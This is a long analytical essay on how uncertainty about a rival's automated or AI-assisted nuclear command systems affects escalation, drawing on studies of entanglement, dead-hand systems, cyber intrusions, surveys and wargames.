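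The program would be safest if it looked for reasons to doubt an alarm while satellites and radar continued to send separate data to separate groups of officers. Combining the data into a single score would be faster, but it would recreate the shared-fault problem and remove the comparison that exposed the errors in 1979 and 1980. A could choose between these designs and test the one it picked, but B, which would suffer from a mistaken launch, would have to guess which design A was using and how well it worked.

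## Attacks on a command system that the attacker does not understand

A state can damage its rival's nuclear command system without meaning to, because many of the system's radars, satellites and communication links also serve conventional forces. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) calls such connections between nuclear and non-nuclear forces "entanglement". According to the paper, China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war. An attacker that does not know how much of the rival's command system is automated cannot predict how the rival's nuclear forces will respond to the damage.

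### Why a state would hit dual-use targets

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for attacks that are meant to gain an advantage in a conventional war but also harm the enemy's nuclear command system. For example, the United States might destroy Russia's early-warning radars to protect American satellites, because the radars also track objects in space and could help Russia attack those satellites. China or Russia might attack American warning satellites because these satellites help missile defences stop conventional missiles.

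Acton expects such attacks to become more tempting. NATO keeps few forces in the Baltic states, so in a war there the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command sites, to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. Deploying long-range conventional hypersonic gliders would also give the United States a reason to blind Russian warning satellites, which may so far have had no part in conventional fighting. Those satellites would probably be the best existing means of detecting a glider's launch, because these manoeuvring weapons are largely invisible to missile-warning radars.

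Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American system with fewer back-ups. An article in War on the Rocks counted only six planned satellites for detecting a nuclear attack and four for communicating with nuclear forces, though the plans may have changed since.

AI could add data centres to the list of targets, and the same data centre might house both software that selects conventional targets and software that combines sensor data for nuclear warning. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study of the three largest nuclear powers, treats the danger of an AI system becoming a single point of failure as one of three main factors in nuclear risk. The attacker might also be a state with no nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI-enabled conventional weapons could let even technologically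 limited states disrupt a nuclear power's forces.

Acton, Li and Zhao describe three ways an incidental attack could lead to nuclear escalation. China or Russia might conclude that its nuclear forces were in danger and disperse them or threaten to use them. The United States, which worries less about losing its forces, might still mistake an attack on its warning satellites for preparation for a nuclear strike. Or it might fear losing the sensors it would need to find enemy missiles later, and decide to act while it still had them.

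According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017), Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles if it lost its warning satellites. It would probably not launch them until its ground radars had confirmed an attack or been destroyed. The United States could therefore meet both conditions without any nuclear purpose if it attacked the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, and then the radars to protect its own satellites.

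Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, argues that militaries expect to attack enemy communications but plan without considering the escalation that could follow. He doubts that civilian leaders understand this, and thinks they might approve a "conventional" attack whose consequences were not conventional.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the theory. They consider "use it or lose it" false logic and point out that states have often used dual-capable systems without causing a nuclear war. Their first point has some merit, since a government with secure submarines gains little by launching early. The historical record is weaker evidence, because no nuclear power has yet blinded another's warning satellites during a war. Li and Zhao, writing about China, consider the risks real and growing, but somewhat less serious than many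 foreign experts believe.

### A cut link, step by step

Suppose A and B have been fighting at sea for a week, and A fires a conventional missile at a relay station on B's coast. A's planners chose the station because it sends target data to B's anti-ship missiles. They do not know that it also carries a signal that B's capital sends every few minutes to a reserve nuclear command post to show that the leadership is still in contact.

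The signal stops. Equipment at the post tries two backup routes, but one uses a cable that runs through the same station, and the other uses a satellite that A has been jamming for days. After ten minutes without a signal, a program at the post checks its list of attack indicators. The list includes loss of the signal, as well as air raids near the capital and strikes on military headquarters, both of which have happened that week. The program reports a probable decapitation attack. B's president is alive in a bunker and knows only that some of his communication lines have failed.

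What happens next depends on B's rules. The report may go to an officer who looks for another way to reach the capital. It may activate authority that B's leaders gave their commanders in advance. Or the program may order mobile launchers to disperse without human approval. An hour later, A's satellites detect launchers leaving their garages, and A cannot tell whether the president, a local commander or a program sent them.

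A needs to know whether B's president or a program ordered the move, because each calls for a different response. If the president ordered it, A could tell him that the relay station was the only target. If a program ordered it because of the silence, a message to the president would not help until he could reach the command post. Ending the jamming of the satellite would help more, but it would also restore communications B needs for the conventional war. A's leaders would have to accept this disadvantage based on a guess about software they had never seen.

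Silence is also much weaker evidence of decapitation in wartime than in peacetime, because ordinary fighting cuts communication links. Suppose a decapitation attack would certainly silence the capital and has a 1 per cent chance of happening on any day of the war. If other causes cut the link on 20 per cent of days, a silence means decapitation only about 5 per cent of the time. But if the program's designers assumed a peacetime failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the program would calculate a probability of 91 per cent. B's engineers could correct the rate as the fighting spread, but A would not know whether they had.

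The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how badly communications can fail even when nobody has targeted them. Bracken recounts that NORAD asked three times for someone from the civil aviation authority to join the Pentagon's emergency call. An official joined 14 minutes after the first request and knew nothing about emergency procedures. A nuclear exercise under way that day involved loading live warheads onto bombers, including at the base where President Bush's plane was due to refuel. Vladimir Putin sought reassurance about the raised American alert level, but the White House could not reach Bush to respond. Moscow and Washington were not in a crisis that day, so Putin could wait for an explanation.

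### Three kinds of command after the link fails

The effect of a cut link depends on who or what can still order a launch.

| Who or what can order a launch | What loss of communications would do | The attacker's likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders only | Delay their orders, and press them to act while other links still work | Believing that it has disarmed the rival |
| Commanders with predelegated authority | Possibly free them to launch on their own judgement | Relying on a deal with leaders who cannot reach them |
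| A dead hand | Meet one condition for launch, or perhaps the only one | Misjudging which conditions remain |

If only B's leaders can order a launch, cutting off all their communications with the missile forces prevents a launch for a while, but the attacker may mistake this for a lasting result. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) considers a cyber "kill switch" for nuclear command fanciful, because a state with enough time could find non-electronic ways to send its orders. He thinks an attacker would get a "pause button" at best.

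A partial loss of communications may be more dangerous than a complete one. Leaders who have lost two of their four links can still launch, but have reason to fear they soon won't be able to. The pressure to launch is greater if they rely on launch on warning and the attack has also destroyed radars. Acton thinks a government in this position would be more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to frighten its opponent into stopping than to attempt a disarming strike.

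Acton warns that, under predelegation, commanders who are out of contact could mistake a local communications failure for an attack. He adds that fear of cyber attack might lead a state to give launch authority to fairly junior officers, because they can issue orders without electronic links, and there are many more of them. If ten isolated commanders each had an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking lost contact for an attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10 per cent.

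A may not realise that these commanders matter. It might agree a ceasefire with B's president and relax while a missile brigade that lost contact that morning still follows its wartime instructions. Each further link A cuts makes it harder for the president to tell his forces that the fighting has ended.

A dead hand may be safer or more dangerous than predelegation, depending on its trigger. Perimeter required evidence of nuclear explosions as well as lost communications, so a cut link alone would not have caused a launch, but it would have left fewer safeguards against a false report of an explosion. A system that launched on silence and a few other signs of attack would be far more dangerous in a conventional war. With either system, A might attack communications to disable the dead hand and instead help meet the conditions for launch.

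Doubt about which arrangement B uses should make A careful. On the scale used earlier, a nuclear attack by B does 100 units of harm to A. Suppose that destroying the relay station would spare A one unit of harm in the conventional war. If the silence had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear launch, that risk would cancel the gain. A government that made this comparison would leave many dual-use targets alone. But if Bracken is right about military planning, the people choosing targets may count the gain and leave out the risk.

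### When looking for the answer resembles an attack

A could try to settle the question before a war by spying on B's command network, but this would require access to some of the systems B guards most closely. If B discovered the intrusion, it would have to work out what A wanted.

Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* why B would struggle to do so. Powerful cyber attacks usually require long preparation inside the target's network, and the target often cannot distinguish this preparation from espionage. An intruder who began by collecting intelligence can switch to preparing an attack without any visible sign. Buchanan had earlier called the underlying problem the cybersecurity dilemma, in which a state that enters a rival's network for its own safety gives the rival reason to feel less safe.

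The dilemma is especially severe for questions about automation. A may want to know whether B has a dead hand in order to avoid triggering it, but a state planning to disable one would start by seeking the same information. A's intentions may also change once it has the answer. B could therefore reasonably worry even if A's original purpose was entirely defensive.

Buchanan and Cunningham note that states have to start preparing an attack long before a crisis, but are more likely to find intruders during one because they search their networks harder. B might then find an intrusion that A had carried out two years earlier as routine intelligence work, and conclude that A was about to strike.

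Buchanan and Cunningham set out four ways a government might respond to an intrusion. It might use force because it considers the intrusion a serious threat, or because the intrusion adds to other reasons it already has for fighting. It might dismiss the threat as bluster, or take it seriously but hold back for political or strategic reasons. Studies have found little connection between cyber attacks and escalation, which suggests that the last two responses are more likely. But when the article appeared, China and the United States had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. They conclude that the risk of escalation "cannot be dismissed". Buchanan and Cunningham also found that Chinese writings recognise how hard it is to tell preparation from attack but do not discuss the escalation that could result.

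Even if B were certain that A was only spying, it might fear that A would use the information to find and destroy its weapons. Acton contrasts cyber espionage with satellite surveillance, where a state generally cannot tell whether camouflage has hidden its launchers, whereas a state that finds an intruder in its network knows that some of its defences have failed. A state that fears undetectable cyber attacks may also mistake an ordinary malfunction for one.

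B could also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, American officials preparing to bomb Iraq discovered that someone had broken into military networks, and they assumed Iraq was responsible. Acton writes that the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

B may respond to the discovery by changing the arrangements A was trying to understand. Acton suggests that fear of hacking could lead states to predelegate launch authority or remove the electronic locks on their weapons. A's information would then be out of date, and its attempt to find out whether B had loosened control might have caused B to loosen it.

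### The Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested how people respond to weaknesses in nuclear command. The game was run over two years with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which disputed territory with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in the territory and mobilised its forces. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. For each scenario, teams wrote a plan and chose from 16 actions, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack.

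The researchers randomly gave teams an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a cyber capability that could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and the vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to the team. The descriptions of the two were almost identical, and in both the attack had a high probability of success but would last for an unknown time.

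The game tested three hypotheses. If uncertainty leads to pre-emption, teams with a vulnerability should be the most likely to use nuclear weapons, because they fear losing those weapons. If uncertainty leads to restraint, those teams should be less likely to use them. If misplaced certainty is the danger, teams with an exploit should be the most aggressive, particularly in counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces.

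| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Teams in second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 24 |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 26 |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | 23 |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | 24 |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The percentages imply that about eight teams did in the second, all of them among the 50 with an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance of all eight being in that group would be about 0.4 per cent. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much less reliable because it represents roughly five teams against three.

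The results give little support to the pre-emption hypothesis. No team's plan linked nuclear use to fear about its own vulnerability. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

Teams with an exploit were much bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of those with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams whose written plans discussed counterforce, 19 combined a cyber attack on nuclear command with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) had argued in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber operations against nuclear command could undermine deterrence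 and make war more likely. The game supports that concern, but suggests that the danger comes more from the attacker's confidence than from the victim's fear.

Vulnerability also led many teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by predelegating or automating launch authority. One planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that rule, a cyber attack meant to prevent a nuclear launch could cause one. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams made such plans, so the game cannot show how common this response would be.

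The result about predelegation and automation is the most relevant to doubt about a rival's command system. It suggests why a state might automate during a crisis, and why its rival would have reason to wonder whether it had. However, the players spent about three hours on an imaginary war, and only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise. A real government would also have to persuade its generals and engineers, who might refuse, and building the system might take months.

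The restraint finding is harder to apply, since players with a vulnerability held back partly because they doubted their own weapons. A state unsure whether its rival has a dead hand has no such reason to doubt its own forces. It might still hold back for fear of triggering the rival's system, but the game did not vary what teams knew about Other State's automation.

The same omission affects the finding about confidence. Teams with an exploit had information that it would probably stop Other State from launching, and nothing in the scenario suggested that Other State's missiles might launch because communications had failed. A warning about this might have discouraged some teams, since players already gave fear of nuclear retaliation as one reason for not using the exploit. Others might have ignored it, because players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's, even though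 the two descriptions were nearly the same. Real leaders may be just as ready to assume that an attack on a poorly understood command system will work.

Some teams hoped to deter Other State by telling it about their automated or predelegated forces. Each team played without an opponent, so nobody had to decide whether to believe these claims.

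## Announcing or hiding automation

The wargame teams that planned to tell Other State about their automated forces were relying on the old idea in nuclear strategy that a leader can make a threat more believable by giving up the power to call it off.

The idea addresses the difficulty of making a nuclear threat credible. Suppose B seizes an island from A and warns that it will launch a nuclear weapon if A tries to take the island back. A could retaliate against a launch, so B's president would be risking his own cities for an island. A may reasonably conclude that he is bluffing.

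Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where he might slip. In the same way, B's president can frighten A by persuading it that the crisis might get out of his control, even if A doubts he would choose nuclear war.

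### Throwing out the steering wheel

Strategists often explain commitment through the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees him throw it out and still has his own wheel. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

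Governments can give up some control by threatening in public, so that backing down would humiliate the leader, by putting missiles on high alert, or by delegating launch authority to officers. In each case a person still has to choose to launch. In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that an automated launch system goes further, because the prospect of enemy retaliation does not affect a program's output unless its designers have included it.

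Many scholars doubt that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept their presence. India fought back, and sceptics cite the resulting Kargil War as a failure of nuclear blackmail. Their main objection is that nobody believes such threats, and automation would address it.

But a leader who cannot call off a threat also cannot correct a mistake. In RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report, the political scientist Nathan Orlando says that certainty is the main advantage of a dead hand, but that deterrence also depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess. One example he gives is from October 1960, when a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Its signals had bounced off the moon rising over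 Norway, and the station corrected the report before NORAD had told the president. A system that launched at the first sign of attack would have left no time for the correction.

### How much belief a threat needs

A does not have to be sure that B has automated its threat before giving way. Suppose that losing the island costs A 20 and a nuclear attack costs it 100. A should then give way if it thinks the chance of a launch is above 20 per cent. If B's president makes the decision, A puts that chance at 5 per cent. If a program makes it, A puts the chance at 90 per cent, allowing for a fault or a hidden override. With *a* as the probability that B has automated, the chance of a launch if A lands on the island is

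0.05(1 − a) + 0.90a = 0.05 + 0.85a

This passes 0.20 when *a* reaches 17.6 per cent. A could think B was very likely bluffing about the program and still be right to give up the island.

The calculation changes if the program might also launch by mistake when A stays away. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, A's expected loss from giving way rises to 20 + 30*a*, so giving way is better only if *a* is above 27 per cent. If the chance is 70 per cent, then even if A were certain that the program was running, it would expect to lose 90 whether or not it gave way. A threat coerces by making defiance more dangerous than compliance, and a program that may launch by mistake makes compliance dangerous too.

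Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help the state making the threat (here, B), because the target (A) might back down to avoid one. That is plausible if backing down ends the crisis and B then switches the program off. If B leaves it on, A has given up the island and still faces the same risk of an accident.

### A dead hand kept secret

If B installs such a program and tells nobody, A's estimate of *a* does not change, so A is no more likely to give way. The secret program therefore adds no deterrence, but it carries the same risk of a mistaken launch as an announced one. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers.

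The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. American planners might have found an attack on the Soviet leadership less attractive if they had known that it would not prevent retaliation. The officials who proposed notifying the adversary of an automatic mode evidently understood this, but their proposal was rejected.

Moscow's reasons for keeping Perimeter secret are largely inferred. One view is that the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders themselves. A general secretary facing an uncertain warning would have been calmer knowing he could leave retaliation to the crew in the bunker, whether or not Washington knew about the system. If that was its main purpose, Perimeter made a mistaken Soviet launch less likely, and the usual objection to secret doomsday machines applies to it only in part.

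Secrecy also had practical advantages. An announcement would have encouraged American intelligence to look for the bunker, the radio stations and the command rockets, and revealed that Soviet leaders feared being killed in a first strike. And the Soviet military habitually kept far less important things secret. These explanations are compatible, and the calming view has the most support from what is known of the design. But it explains why Moscow didn't need to announce the system better than why it wanted to keep it secret, since telling the Americans would have added deterrence without losing the calming effect.

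Russia has since confirmed that Perimeter exists but has left much about it unclear, and a government may prefer such ambiguity. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it with Washington's refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan, and suggest that ambiguity could create some fear of automation while limiting the damage to a state's reputation and the risk of escalation. In the example above, a rumour that raised *a* to 20 per cent would make A give way, as long as A did not also fear an accident.

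### Claims that both honest and dishonest governments would make

B gains by claiming that its nuclear command is automated when it wants to coerce A, and by claiming that humans are in control when it wants to reassure A. B can make either claim whether or not it is true, so A learns little from either.

Suppose A thinks that 10 per cent of governments in B's position would really have automated, and that all of them would announce it. If one in ten of the other governments would bluff, an announcement should raise A's estimate from 10 to 53 per cent. If half of them would bluff, it should rise to only 18 per cent, and if all of them would, it should stay at 10. Even 18 per cent is just above the 17.6 per cent needed to make A give up the island. So bluffing can work even when the target suspects it, which gives governments more reason to bluff.

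Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge this incentive in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They add that a claim of automation is less believable because leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, and that governments are unlikely to prove such a claim by sharing their source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

They also list things that might make a claim of automation more believable:

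- a demonstration or test of the system
- a public statement that puts the leader's reputation at stake, or a private one to the target government
- a leader with a great deal to lose, for instance one who is being beaten on the battlefield
- an autocracy known to distrust its own officers
- a record of telling the truth about such systems
- intelligence from spies or intercepted messages.

A demonstration can show that a program is able to launch a missile, but not that the program will be in control during next week's crisis. Public statements are also hard to verify. If A gives way, nobody learns whether B was bluffing. If A stands firm and nothing happens, B's president can say that he switched the system off at the last moment to prevent nuclear war, and his own public cannot check. Intelligence is probably the best evidence on the list because B does not choose what A's spies report,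 though B may try to deceive them.

Claims of human control are no easier to check. The Canary, a British news site, quotes the minister Lord Coaker promising that, however Britain uses AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In the same answer, he declined to give details of nuclear command. A government that had automated much of its warning system could have given the same answer, though his promise may well be true and Britain has good reasons for keeping the details secret.

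In the example, if every government would claim to have human control whether or not it did, the claim would leave A's estimate at 10 per cent. The claim would be more informative if a government expected exposure of a lie to harm it.

B might also want to frighten A's leaders by telling them privately that its system is automated, while telling its own voters and allies that people are in charge. A would then have to decide which statement was for show. The same problem arises with smaller signals, such as the autonomy settings of forces, which players in a RAND wargame used as signals. In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) wants decision-makers to separate serious nuclear threats, which demand a countermove, from noise that plays on nuclear anxiety. An announcement of automation would be unusually hard to classify, because B might later change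 the software even if the announcement was insincere.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument on British adults and members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

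In one version of the scenario, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not, and whether Britain should cross the line.

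Study 1, in September 2023, had 800 participants, about 400 for each version. It used stark wording, in which a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Study 2, in February 2024, had about 1,060 new participants and dropped that statement because a real system might have an override. Study 3, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 MPs. Because there were so few, each MP read both versions, in random order.

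| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 adults | Study 2: about 1,060 adults | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No clear difference | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

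In study 1, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about Putin's personal threat. Depending on the version, 42 to 47 per cent still supported crossing it. The nine-point fall among MPs amounts to ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes meaningful but modest and the results somewhat inconsistent. Automation made the threat more believable to the public in both studies, but reliably reduced support for defying it in only one. Among MPs, it reduced that support without making the threat more believable.

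In study 1, automation raised the public's perceived danger of crossing the line by about 12 points and the perceived danger of an accident by about 13. If participants kept the two questions apart, they did not think automation had made obedience any safer relative to defiance, yet they became more opposed to defiance. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO stayed out. Or the idea of a computer with nuclear weapons may simply have frightened them, which would still help Putin. In the study's analysis, belief that Russia would carry out the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to back down.

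### The doubt that nobody tested

Every participant read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Those who read the automated version also learned that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz included these details to compare two strong threats. They say that uncertainty about whether such a system was on could reduce the threat's effect, and they leave that question to future research.

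The experiments therefore bear only indirectly on a state that doubts its rival's automation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* nevertheless suggests, based on its results, that a reasonable, non-zero probability of automation might be enough to make a target consider backing down. The arithmetic of the island example supports this, but the surveys do not test it. A test would tell some participants that intelligence agencies were sure of the automation, others that the agencies were divided, and others that Putin had claimed it and nobody could confirm it. If support for defying Russia rose steadily as the evidence weakened, doubt would be reducing the threat's coercive effect, whereas a fall in support would mean that doubt was itself frightening.

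The MPs seem to have been unsure how the system would behave, even though they had been told its design and current setting. They read that a launch would follow automatically, but on average put the chance of one at only 39 per cent. They may have expected an override, a malfunction, or a quiet order from Putin to turn the system off.

Schwartz and Horowitz think uncertainty may explain why MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. An MP might put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent in both versions but feel much less confident in that estimate for a machine. With nuclear war possible, he might then back down because it is safer. The researchers compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving could bring an infinite loss.

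This explanation works only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds or give extra weight to the worst case. Many people do, so the suggestion is reasonable. But an MP who only wanted to minimise expected losses would treat a known 39 per cent chance the same as one equally likely to be 9 or 69 per cent, because the average is the same. Pascal's wager is less helpful, because if nuclear war counted as an infinite loss, a 38.5 per cent chance of it under Putin's personal control would already have been reason enough to back down, and automation could not have strengthened that reason.

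Two other explanations do not rely on uncertainty. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs may have thought voters would more readily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented machine than from another of Putin's threats. Or MPs may have felt they could still negotiate with Putin after crossing his line, but not with a program. The MPs were not asked for their reasons, so the study cannot show which explanation is right. The difference should also be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it, because the study had 117 participants and the p-value was about 0.02.

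The MPs' answers also do not show what a British cabinet would do. Most MPs are not nuclear specialists, and they were answering a questionnaire. Ministers in a real crisis would have allies, military advice and conflicting intelligence reports to consider.

### The same signal in Russian and Western terms

Even a true announcement that the adversary believes could mislead if the two governments have different ideas of what deterrence involves. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, compares the English word with the Russian *sderzhivanie*, which is closer in meaning to restraining or holding back. Western deterrence centres on threatening to respond if the enemy acts, while the Russian concept includes early, active steps to keep the enemy from acting at all. These steps can be military or non-military, and are taken in peace as well as war.

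Suppose that during a crisis in the Baltic, Russia announced that software would disperse its mobile missile launchers whenever NATO aircraft came near. Russian planners might regard this as *sderzhivanie*, a firm early step that would restrain NATO and make war less likely. NATO officials who expected a country to act on a deterrent threat only after someone crossed a line might see the moving launchers as preparation to attack. If NATO then put its own forces on alert, Russian planners could conclude that they had not been firm enough.

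Silence about automation can be just as ambiguous. In its 2024 nuclear policy document, as Zatsepina quotes it, Russia values an adversary's "uncertainty regarding the scale, time and place of retaliatory action". Moscow might therefore regard refusing to explain how much of its command system is automated as ordinary deterrence, while Western officials, who tend to prefer transparency, might assume that it was hiding something aggressive. Moscow might also distrust a Western promise of human control. Russian military thought includes "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that he chooses what you want, and an officer trained in that tradition might suspect that the promise was meant to manipulate him.

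Zatsepina worries most that software could entrench such misreadings. If engineers built Western assumptions about deterrence into a program that assesses Russian behaviour, the program could work as designed and still classify a restraining move as an attack. Human analysts already make this kind of error. Some Western analysts have argued that Russia plans to exploit a shortage of small American nuclear weapons, but Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, find no such reasoning in Russian military doctrine. They think Moscow is counting on the United States to care less about a distant regional war.

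In her article, she studies doctrine and language and makes no claim about what Russia has actually automated. The contrast between the two traditions can also be overstated, since NATO too moves forces early in a crisis and American presidents have valued ambiguity over Taiwan. The argument is most convincing as a warning that A needs to know what B's announcement means to B, which A cannot learn by finding out whether the announcement is true.

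### Arming in response

A state might win a crisis with an automated threat but end up worse off, because the countries it threatened would arm themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz expected signs of this reaction and predicted that, compared with Putin's personal threat, the automated one would make Russia seem more dangerous, raise support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference on any of the three.

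That result is weaker evidence against the objection than it appears. Participants who read about any explicit nuclear threat already saw Russia as very dangerous and had little appetite for disarmament, so automation had little room to strengthen either attitude. The 2025 version of the paper also compares both explicit threats with a vague warning from Putin. The explicit threats increased fear of Russia, support for a significant rise in defence spending and opposition to disarmament. They also worked better in the short run, with support for crossing the line at 45 per cent after an explicit threat and 54 per cent after the vague warning. Since leaders usually prefer vague threats, a government that moved from hints to an announced automatic launch system would probably provoke its adversary to arm, though the explicitness of the threat might matter more than the automation.

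Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the benefits would come sooner than the drawbacks. The target might back down within days, while new weapons would take years to build. A leader who was losing a war might well accept that trade-off, and the prospect of a rearmed NATO in ten years would do little to restrain him.

The surveys asked about budgets and disarmament, but a rival government could also respond by automating. Zatsepina expects AI in nuclear command to create the same kind of dilemma as cyber espionage, with the added fear of falling behind. She thinks Russian leaders are especially prone to this, because the Soviet habit of trying to "catch up and overtake" the United States survives in how they talk about AI.

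If A responds to B's announcement by automating its own threats, B loses the advantage it was seeking. In the game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver can still steer. B may not know that A has also automated, since A may keep its program secret, or may announce it and fail to convince B. B could then press on because it expects A's leaders to back down, even though they no longer can.

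## What wargames and simulations show

Players in the cyber-nuclear wargame learned nothing about their rival's automation, while participants in the Estonia surveys read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. The closest published test of uncertainty about a rival's automation appears to be a pair of wargames that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, compares how national security professionals handled a crisis when they did and did not know how much a nuclear-armed rival relied on AI.

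### The CSIS games

The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They acted for Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Green's rival, Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones.

The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups read the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's goals, but different intelligence estimates. One group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not what role it played in Purple's decisions. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves, without telling the players, so that Purple became more aggressive in each of three rounds, whatever Green did.

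In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options each for diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players then chose a military response and which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

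In the third round, Purple launched conventional strikes across the region, hitting Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases. Purple warned that it might use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. In every round, players rated the risk that their own response would lead to nuclear escalation.

| Measure | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
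|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of responses, round one | Several kinds combined | Several kinds combined | No |
| Overall strength of responses, round one | Similar | Similar | No |
| Choices at the lowest level, round one | 10 | 4 | Part of the comparison above |
| Choices at level 3, round one | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | Part of the comparison above |
| Part of the network to attack | Leaned towards decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
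| Perceived nuclear risk, rounds two and three | Similar | Similar | No |
| Military response, round three | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

In the first round, players who did not know about Purple's AI were more diplomatic and more inquisitive. They wanted more contact with Purple, directly and through third parties, and some proposed moving ships and aircraft away from it. But they also wanted more surveillance to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread Green's intentions. They worried that Purple would notice the surveillance and deploy forces in response, but decided the information was worth the risk. CSIS interprets their preference for level 3 actions as probing to test what Purple could do and how far it would go.

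Doubt could plausibly cause escalation through probing, because an action meant to reveal how a rival's software reacts also gives that software something to react to. The players who knew about Purple's AI saw the same danger in surveillance but thought it was small. They reasoned that many past deployments did not lead to war, so a program trained on them should rarely predict war from another one. That argument is sound if the program's designers built in a realistic estimate of how rare wars are, but it would fail for a program trained mainly on simulated attacks.

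In the second round, players without the information wanted to hit Purple's weapons. They could not tell how Purple would decide whether to retaliate, so they tried to reduce what it could retaliate with. They preferred a physical strike to a cyber attack because it would be quick and visible. Some also worried that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with old information and make their advice worse, a simpler version of the relay station problem.

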